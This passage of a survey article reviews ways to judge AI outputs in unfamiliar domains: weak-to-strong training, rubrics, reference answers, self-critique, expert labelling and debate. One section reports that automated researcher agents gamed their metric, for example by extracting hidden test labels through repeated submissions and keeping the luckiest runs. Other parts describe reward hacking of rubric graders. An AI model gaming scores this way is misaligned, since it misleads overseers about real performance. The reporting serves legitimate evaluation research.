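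Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little relation to how hard problems were for models. They argue that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer because their "hard" sets contained many problems that were easy for models. This can explain only part of the transfer Sun and colleagues found on MATH, where their starting model solved 28.2% of the easy problems and 12.2% of the hard ones.

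Other results on problem-solving models conflict. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models that practised on easier problems did not carry their gains over to harder ones, while models that practised on hard problems could also do easy ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes a different form of training, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on them. Students that practised on grade-school problems finished within two points of those that practised on very hard ones. The teacher's feedback may have made up for what the grade-school problems lacked.

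Even if a judge can handle harder work, training it on labels from easy tasks may not teach it which feature of that work to judge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a very simple judge that reads a language model's internal activity, on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to pick the correct solution to school mathematics problems. In some tests they made one solution stand out, for instance by adding punctuation or mentioning in the prompt that a character agreed with it.

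The probe and methods that use no labels both did worse on such data. Most methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. Combining easy labels with label-free methods only partly helped. An easy-to-hard test on clean data can therefore overstate how well a method works, because correctness may be the most noticeable difference between two answers in that data.

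### Answers from stronger models

Mistakes can also become harder to find when the problems stay the same but a stronger model writes the answers. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as a judge, it rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves, while stronger ones would make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

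Singh and colleagues measured what this costs a judge trained on weaker models' answers. Each of their test pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so the judge cannot choose by recognising the better model's style. The tests on weaker and stronger answers use identical questions, none of which appeared in training. Their main measure is:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

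J_weak is the judge trained on weaker models' answers, and Acc_strong and Acc_weak are its consistent accuracies on stronger and weaker models' answers. A negative FutureProof value means the judge does worse on the stronger answers. Singh and colleagues trained three models with each of three recipes: imitation, contrast, and both combined. The value was negative in all nine cases, from −0.9 to −6.2 points. The table shows the results on olympiad-style mathematics for the combined recipe. Random guessing would score 25%.

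| Judge | Training | Accuracy on weaker answers | Accuracy on stronger answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weaker answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral-8B | Weaker answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Stronger answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
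| Mistral-24B | Weaker answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Stronger answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The untrained judges also did worse on the stronger answers, losing 3.5 points on average compared with 3.6 for the nine trained judges. A negative FutureProof is therefore weak evidence that a judge's training has gone out of date, because stronger answers may simply be harder to judge.

The effect of retraining is better evidence. Judges trained on stronger answers beat those trained on weaker answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points when both judged stronger answers. All but one of the retrained judges did better on stronger answers than on weaker ones, so judges can learn to handle them. The retrained judges lost little on the older material, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the old ones. However, retraining requires correct labels for the stronger models' answers. Singh and colleagues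 had these labels because their questions have known answers, but a developer in an unseen domain usually lacks them.

FutureProof can also improve when the judge has not. Singh and colleagues further trained existing judges on stronger answers. For Ministral-8B, trained by contrast, this raised FutureProof from −1.6 to −0.4 because accuracy on weaker answers fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. Accuracy on stronger answers stayed at about 54.9%. A developer should therefore look at both accuracies, not only the difference between them.

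All these losses depend on the subject. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, judges trained on weaker answers lost at most 1.8 points on stronger ones.

New questions affected the judges' accuracy more than stronger answers did, even though they came from the same collection as the training questions. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on fresh answers to its training questions with its accuracy on unseen questions. In mathematics, the judges scored an average of 4.9 points lower on the unseen questions. Mistral-24B, trained on stronger answers with the combined recipe, fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. Untrained judges did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions were not much harder. The trained judges may have partly remembered which answers were right. If so, testing a judge on new answers to its training questions would overstate how well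 it judges.

### Weak-to-strong training

Easy-to-hard methods use reliable labels on easy tasks. Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, uses unreliable labels on the hard tasks themselves, with the weak teacher standing in for human supervisors. The performance gap recovered is the share of the gap between the teacher and a ceiling model that the student closes. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling model 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has recovered 0, and one that scores 58% has a value of −0.1.

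A student model can surpass its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn. If a teacher mislabels 30 of every 100 pairs at random, the student cannot predict which ones, so the best rule it can learn is the true one, and it may end up far more accurate than its teacher. But if the teacher makes the same number of mistakes because it always prefers the longer answer, the student can learn that rule and repeat every mistake. The student's existing knowledge also matters, since the labels only have to point it towards something it can already recognise.

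### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a large improvement on this measure. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) and the fuller technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), describe how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better training methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. All three tasks involved judging: choosing the better of two chat answers, deciding whether a mathematics solution was correct, and deciding whether a program was correct.

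Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents, which shared their findings and code, recovered 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Some of their methods were simple. One, which recovered 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the pairs the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. Another, which recovered 0.93, used a signal inside the strong model that separated true from false verdicts, and gave more weight to pairs where this signal agreed with the teacher.

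The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they selected their methods on the same test data that produced the 0.97. As a fairer test, the researchers took two methods the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. The best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result for code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the strong model's untrained verdicts, which were much poorer for code.

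The method gave no significant gain in a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems. The improvement on chat preferences was 0.5 percentage points, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, it was one that had recovered 0.78. The method depends on how strongly the untrained model prefers one answer to the other, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring them, so the failure may reflect this trial more than the approach.

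The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the right verdict. They also worked out which model had written each program and which models were more often right.
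- Some trained with many random starting values and kept the luckiest result.
- Some extracted the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had removed the labels from the agents' workspace and balanced the code data by difficulty, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected tricks. Some of the tricks also worked on the harder mathematics and code problems that the researchers had set aside to test transfer. A method can therefore pass an easy-to-hard test by exploiting a pattern that easy and hard problems share.

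### Weak models' errors and human errors

A high performance gap recovered is reassuring about human supervision only if small models err in roughly the way people do. Kordi and colleagues found that questions hard for people are often not the ones hard for models, which suggests that the two make mistakes on different questions. Whether the mistakes follow a pattern matters even more. A tiny model makes many errors because it lacks ability, and some of these may be too erratic for a student model to copy. Human errors often follow shared beliefs and tastes that are common in a language model's training text. The student may therefore learn the human verdict more easily than the true one, much as Canavan and colleagues' methods found political leaning more readily than truth.

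One reply is that a small model is still a useful first test, since a method that cannot overcome a small model's errors is unlikely to overcome human errors, which are easier for a model to learn. This justifies rejecting methods that fail the test, but not trusting those that pass. Sun and colleagues instead propose avoiding unreliable labels by training on easy tasks. This keeps the judge from imitating labelling errors, but developers then need to know how far its accuracy extends beyond the labelled tasks.

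A third reply is to experiment with real human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) did so with a method that needs no outside labels. The method searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that contains no contradictions, such as two answers each labeled better than the other. The model then learns from those labels.

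The researchers tested the label-free method on deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that models do much better than people. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test pairs. The label-free method reached 80%, as good as using true labels, while a model given human-labelled examples did worse. This supports part of the objection, because poor human labels did hold the model back. It also shows that the model could do the task and that researchers could elicit this ability without better human labels.

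Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. A reward model from Anthropic's production systems gave these scores, so they measure agreement with an existing judge, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

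The label-free method works only if the model already associates the intended standard with quality. To show this, the researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The same could happen in a new field whose standard of good work differs from anything the model associates with quality.

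## Written criteria, reference answers and model graders as substitutes

A developer with no preference pairs for a new field can write down its standard of good work instead. The standard can be a set of general principles, criteria for a single task or a reference answer, and a language model then grades outputs against it. Some developers also have a model criticise its own work. All these methods need far fewer human decisions than a set of preference pairs. But people still make some decisions, and a mistake in a criterion or a reference answer affects every output graded against it.

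### General principles

A *constitution* is a single list of principles that applies to every task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in training to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A language model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, such as a preference for the less harmful answer, and picks one answer. Its choices become preference labels, and a reward model learns from them in the usual way.

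The people who write the principles decide what matters, but they leave most of the judging to the model. A principle that favours the less harmful answer doesn't settle whether a particular dose of a drug is harmful. The model judges that from what it learned earlier, partly from human feedback. If it knows little about the field, the principle won't supply the missing knowledge.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried a short list of this kind, with items such as "response is concise" applied to every prompt. Models trained with it did worse than models trained with criteria written for each prompt. The researchers argue that generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the errors common in responses to it. A full constitution is longer and more carefully written than their list, so it might do better.

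### Rubrics for a single task

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an output. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI gathered about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts, with reference answers. For each prompt, an OpenAI model used the reference answer to write a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on these prompts. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them using the rubric, and the Qwen model learned to write answers that score higher.

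One medical prompt describes a patient with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of amount) but recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, shown here with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to each category:

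| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula for the total amount | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
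| Doesn't recommend the full amount without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The simplest score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria, here 5.3. A terse answer that gives only the formula and the right dose also avoids the pitfall, so it scores 2.9 / 5.3, or 0.55. A thorough answer that recommends the wrong dose, 400 mEq, but meets every other criterion scores higher, at 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

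Grouping doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Suppose an answer meets all seven criteria and then adds that staff should inject the remaining 630 mEq all at once in the fifth hour. It scores 1.0, although following it would cause the overcorrection it warns about. The grader has applied every criterion correctly, but the rubric covers only the first four hours. Adding a criterion about the fifth hour would catch this answer but not one that invents a drug interaction.

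Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. The grader can then penalise faults the rubric doesn't list, but the score depends more on the grader's own judgement, which the rubric was supposed to replace.

### How much rubrics improve training

Gunjal and colleagues first reported that a model trained with rubrics scored up to 28% higher than one trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. They tested both on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their revised paper reports gains of up to 31% on the full benchmark and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. All three percentages are relative to the other model's score.

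A separate experiment shows where the improvement comes from. The researchers trained models on some of HealthBench's own prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

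When a model had a reference answer to work from, it wrote rubrics that were as useful as the human ones. Without one, its rubrics scored 32.0%, barely better than rating against a reference answer directly. Much of the human judgement in a model-written rubric therefore comes from the reference answer. The 32.0% result is the relevant one for a domain without reference answers, and it is still eight points better than plain ratings.

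The HealthBench gains may also overstate the improvement. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics too, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. A model that had learned to satisfy this grader would have scored well on the test. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence because those questions have known answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, later measured how reliable GPT-4o-mini is at this task. They compared its verdicts on individual criteria with the majority verdict of three leading 2026 models. It matched the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and in most of its errors it gave credit where the panel did not. The researchers examined such errors during training and found three kinds in roughly equal shares: accepting part of a criterion as the whole, assuming something the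 answer never stated, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel 92% of the time but made the same kinds of error.

Even with the stronger grader, training on rubrics made medical answers worse by a measure that didn't use the rubrics. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

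The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can go wrong. Their evidence for this cause is a correlation. Models also made all these judgements, and doctors might see the answers differently. Gunjal and colleagues had found that leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference to a model's score. They suspect that model-written pitfalls are too vague to catch real errors.

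Several methods try to repair rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Both require recognising bad answers that the current rubric lets through, which is difficult in a field where nobody has judged such answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this requirement by leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This makes the rubric harder to exploit but doesn't add missing criteria.

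### Criteria from an expert questionnaire

Experts in a neighbouring field may already have a tested set of criteria. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) studied whether such criteria also work in a related field. It used three collections of recorded role-plays from one German university, 195 in total. In two collections, medical students advised patients about tick bites or parents about vaccination. In the third, trainee teachers talked to parents about school. Experts had given each student an overall rating from 1 to 5.

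Four LLM judges, built on small models, rated aspects of each conversation from its transcript, such as how well the student paraphrased the other person, without access to any expert's ratings. A simple statistical model then learned from two of the collections to predict the expert's overall rating, using these scores and measurements of voice and facial expression. It then predicted the ratings in the third collection.

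Across the three collections, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Training on other sessions from the same collection gave 0.42. Most of this advantage disappears when the judges' scores are used alone and both versions are tested on the same groups of sessions. This suggests only that ratings from the other collections were about as useful as a few dozen from the same one.

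One judge's correlation was 0.42 when it rated aspects taken from the medical experts' questionnaires and 0.32 when it rated generic qualities such as clarity and engagement. The number of questions also changed, which may explain part of the difference. Quoting the questionnaires' exact descriptions of each rating level added almost nothing. The predictions were best for the trainee teachers, whose own questionnaire the judges didn't quote.

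This is direct evidence that expert criteria can carry over to a domain that supplied no labels. However, the domains are close, since all the conversations are simulated counselling sessions and the experts' questionnaires cover many of the same techniques. The method still needs expert ratings from the other collections. It ranks sessions better than it scores them. Sessions that experts rated 2 received an average prediction of 3.28, and those rated 5 received 3.94. Hallmen and André therefore recommend it for deciding which sessions to look at first. The judges also rated people who were not trying to please them, whereas a model in training learns to raise the score its judge gives it.

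### Reference answers

A grader can also compare an output with a reference answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent gave a grader the question, the last line of a model's answer and a reference answer written by an expert. The grader decides whether the two answers match, and the score is either 1 or 0, or the probability it assigns to a match. The method relies on human judgement for the reference answer and for the assumption that a good answer has to agree with it.

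Simple rules can check an answer against a reference when the answer is a single number. That was true of only 60.3% of the mathematics problems that Su and colleagues examined and 45.4% of exam questions from many subjects. For the rest, the grader has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Language models seem to do this easily. Verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 on the multi-subject questions.

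The researchers then trained a much smaller grader, with 7 billion parameters, on 160,000 verdicts by the larger Qwen model. These came from school mathematics and college exam questions. To test the small grader outside these domains, they used it to train models on two other collections of questions. For comparison, they trained models with a rule that checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the output. The table shows how often the resulting models were right:

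| Training signal | NaturalReasoning | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word rule | 29.4% | 33.9% |
| Trained grader | 39.8% | 44.0% |

The grader worked on both collections without further training. However, every new question came with a reference answer, so the grader only had to compare two answers, which takes less knowledge of a subject than judging an answer alone. The rule is also a weak baseline when reference answers are whole sentences, because a correct answer rarely repeats them exactly. The larger Qwen model was used both to train the grader and to score the tests, so any leniency the two models share would count as success.

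Other work supports the general finding. At the software company Salesforce, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained graders on 2.5 million examples of several kinds of judging (*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*). Models trained with these graders did up to 14.1% better than models trained with text matching. *RLPR* (2025) uses the probability that the model itself gives to the reference answer as the reward, instead of a grader's score.

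A developer without reference answers might have the grader write its own. Xu and colleagues deliberately avoid this. A wrong reference answer can badly mislead the grader. To write a reference answer, the grader must also solve the problem itself, and the judges that Zhou, Xu and colleagues studied often made mistakes when doing so.

Reference answers are least useful when a task has many good results or calls for something new. A research proposal can be excellent without resembling any existing one. A grader that checks only the final answer also accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes attempts to fix this by adding criteria that penalise faulty steps.

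### Self-critique

In self-critique, a model receives its own output and an instruction to look for faults, often with a principle or rubric. An early stage of Constitutional AI works this way. The model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it, then learns to produce the rewritten answers directly. This version produces no score, but a developer who wants one can have the model grade itself against a rubric, using the same formula as for any other grader. The human judgement comes from the principle or rubric and from the feedback through which the model learned to recognise faults.

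*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompting OpenAI's GPT-5 to check its own work improved the results. The paper describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. GPT-5 often produced files with obvious formatting faults. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told it to check its work, partly by converting files to images and looking at them. The share of agents that inspected their files this way rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of the PDF files, disappeared. Severe formatting errors in presentations fell from 86% to 64%, and the rate at which experts preferred the model's work rose by five percentage points.

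Anyone who opens the file can see these faults, and GPT-5 could recognise them once it looked. Self-critique is much less help with a mistaken belief, because the model is likely to hold the same belief when it checks its work. If the critique is also used as a reward, the model can gain by grading itself generously. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that gains on self-graded rubrics might not hold up under stronger evaluators. In other work they cite, models misled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

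### Experts and a model grader on professional work

GDPval also compares a model grader with experts on work that has no single correct result. The benchmark's tasks come from professionals who average 14 years of experience. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled results. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

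Because this is slow and expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They record each verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between an expert's verdict H and the grader's verdict A is:

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

If an expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, that counts as 0.5 agreement. By this measure, agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% among experts.

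The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader scored 15.7 points above 50% and the experts 20.8, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the gain a second expert would. The experts' own score is also low, so a single expert's verdict is a noisy label.

Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. The grader did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This is a serious weakness for a company that wants to compare its newest model with competitors' models. The averages also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not assess reliably. Some required internet access, and others required running software in languages other than Python.

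OpenAI recommends expert comparison and describes the grader as a cheaper substitute. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so a grader built on a current one might do better. But the work it would judge has also improved, and results from the 2025 grader don't show which change matters more.

### What a developer discloses about training

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun's technical report on its model of that name, separates training tasks whose results can be checked mechanically from those whose results cannot. Each checkable task has its own verifier. For the others, an LLM judge compares the model's answer with a fixed reference answer, and the reward depends on how confidently the judge prefers the model's answer. A penalty discourages answers from growing longer. StepFun also reduces the verdicts to two outcomes because the middle category often disagreed with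 experts' preferences.

During the judge's training, a second model checks its reasoning and lowers its reward when the judge reaches the right verdict through faulty logic. In tests over 200 training steps, this improved results by 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark.

StepFun's judge was trained on preference pairs. In a new domain, the reference answer gives it something to compare against, but its standard for ranking answers still comes from the domains in those pairs.

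## Obtaining the first human judgements in a new domain

Rubrics, reference answers and trained graders all rely on decisions that people made earlier, often about other kinds of work. To find out whether those decisions hold in a new field, a developer needs judgements from people who know it. The first batch is usually small. Baig and colleagues spent about 90 hours of expert time on 92 comparisons. When each comparison takes about an hour of expert time, it matters who the experts are, what question they answer and which outputs they see.

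### Choosing experts and questions

A new field has few specialists, so a developer may have to recruit people from neighbouring fields and prepare them. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, compares those systems with 24 researchers whose experience related directly to the tasks. Before starting, each researcher spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. These researchers did the tasks themselves instead of judging output, but judges could prepare in the same way.

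Experience doesn't always help people who have AI advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked experienced tutors and non-tutors to decide whether tutors had praised students correctly. The experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while the non-tutors followed it more consistently and gained more from it. Following advice helps when the AI is usually right, but in a new domain nobody knows yet whether it is.

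Experts usually compare two outputs instead of scoring each one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) cites cognitive science findings that people are often better at comparing things than rating them. With comparisons, experts also don't have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means in a field with no settled standards.

A short trial can show whether the question is clear. For *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), three experts compared pieces of written feedback on students' homework. They first judged the same ten pairs separately, then discussed their answers. Afterwards, the researchers changed the questionnaire to distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

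### Agreement beyond chance

In that trial, at least two of the three experts agreed on nine of the ten pairs, which is not much more than chance would produce. The experts presumably had a third option, such as a tie, because with only two options at least two of them would have agreed on every pair. If three people pick at random among three options, at least two of them agree 78% of the time.

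Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two people label the same items:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) provides numbers for an example, although its auditors are language models. Three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts, and two of them, Gemini and Claude, agreed closely. Gemini flagged 26.4% of the solutions and Claude 25.8%. By chance, both would flag 6.8% and both would pass 54.6%, so p_e is 61.4%. The reported kappa of 0.81 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 93% of the solutions, since (0.927 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) is 0.81.

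When the two answers in a preference pair win equally often, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 50%, so the AI safety researchers whose preferences matched 53% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.06.

A high kappa means less if the experts influenced one another or relied on the same help. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is weak evidence, but four ratings based on the same critique may hold hardly more information than a single rating. Experts should therefore record their own verdicts before they receive any help or talk to each other.

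### Which outputs to label first

Human labels add the most where a model is likely to be wrong and a person is likely to be right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested whether a model's confidence can identify such cases. A Google DeepMind model searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 AI-written sentences was accurate, repeating this up to 50 times per sentence. Its confidence for each sentence was the share of its verdicts that matched the most common one.

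The model labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was 60.5%, while the human raters' was 71.3%. Using human labels for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

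The approach helped much less in a broader test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, applied it to eight datasets and gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, too little to distinguish from chance in their study. On the three datasets about detecting deception, the model's confidence had no relation to whether it was right.

In a new domain, nobody has checked whether the model's confidence predicts its accuracy, so a developer would do better to label a random sample first. If errors are more common where confidence is low, the developer can spend the rest of the labelling budget on low-confidence cases.

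### Critiques and evidence

When a person can't judge an output unaided, a model can write a critique of it. The person reads both, checks the alleged faults that seem serious, and then gives a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that trained critic models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

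Researchers see similar strengths and faults in AI-written reviews of papers. In a survey at the AAAI-26 conference, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors, and 49.4% said the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. One of the scientists who assessed reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also praised the AI's technical judgement but found that some of the human reviewers' points could only come from years of experience.

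People's opinions of a critique don't show whether it makes their verdicts more accurate. Jain and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by showing different groups of raters different parts of their model's work on sentences where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose significantly only for raters who saw the search results and quotations the model had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the model's verdict was right, this evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

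In a later round, the evidence no longer helped the raters. The pool had become more practised, and its unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. Help that works for beginners in a new domain may need replacing within months.

Help can also make judges more confident without changing their accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model.

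The group with the list was right 73% of the time, the group without it 74%, and ten people who had no AI help 73%. In both main groups, their research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants expected the model to be right and became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. Better guidance might have helped, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points useful.

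### Splitting a task into parts

Another approach is to break a judgement that nobody can make into smaller ones that somebody can. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini did most of the work:

1. The model splits a question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence.
3. People answer the subtasks on which its confidence is below 80%, about a fifth of them.
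4. The model combines all the answers into a final one.

On questions where the model was least confident, splitting the question raised accuracy by 25 points for reading long texts and 10 points for looking up facts, compared with having people answer the whole question. It made no difference to detecting deception and lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 41.7 points. The test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, so a handful of answers can produce a change of this size.

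The failure on deception, however, is clearly explained by the subtasks the model created. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively while giving gardening advice, the model created subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subtask correctly without judging whether the AI was deceptive. Whoever splits a task has to know what the task is meant to test, and that may be the hardest part in an unseen domain.

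A developer can also divide a question among specialists. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from such answers. For each question with K options, the developer picks one option at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" rules out one option. The AI's accuracy A on the questions with a "no" follows from q, the share of them on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option:

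A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. An AI that guesses would avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time, which gives an estimate of 25%, its true accuracy. Because these labels carry less information than full answers, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for the same precision, or about 386 instead of 100 in this example. The method also requires a fixed list of options and specialists who are right about their own options, so it would suit a diagnosis better than a research proposal.

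### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the most recent large test with human judges. It had 507 participants across five experiments, and the questions concerned scientific and technical developments that few people know well. The basic procedure was as follows:

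1. A participant reads two statements, one true and one false, and picks one.
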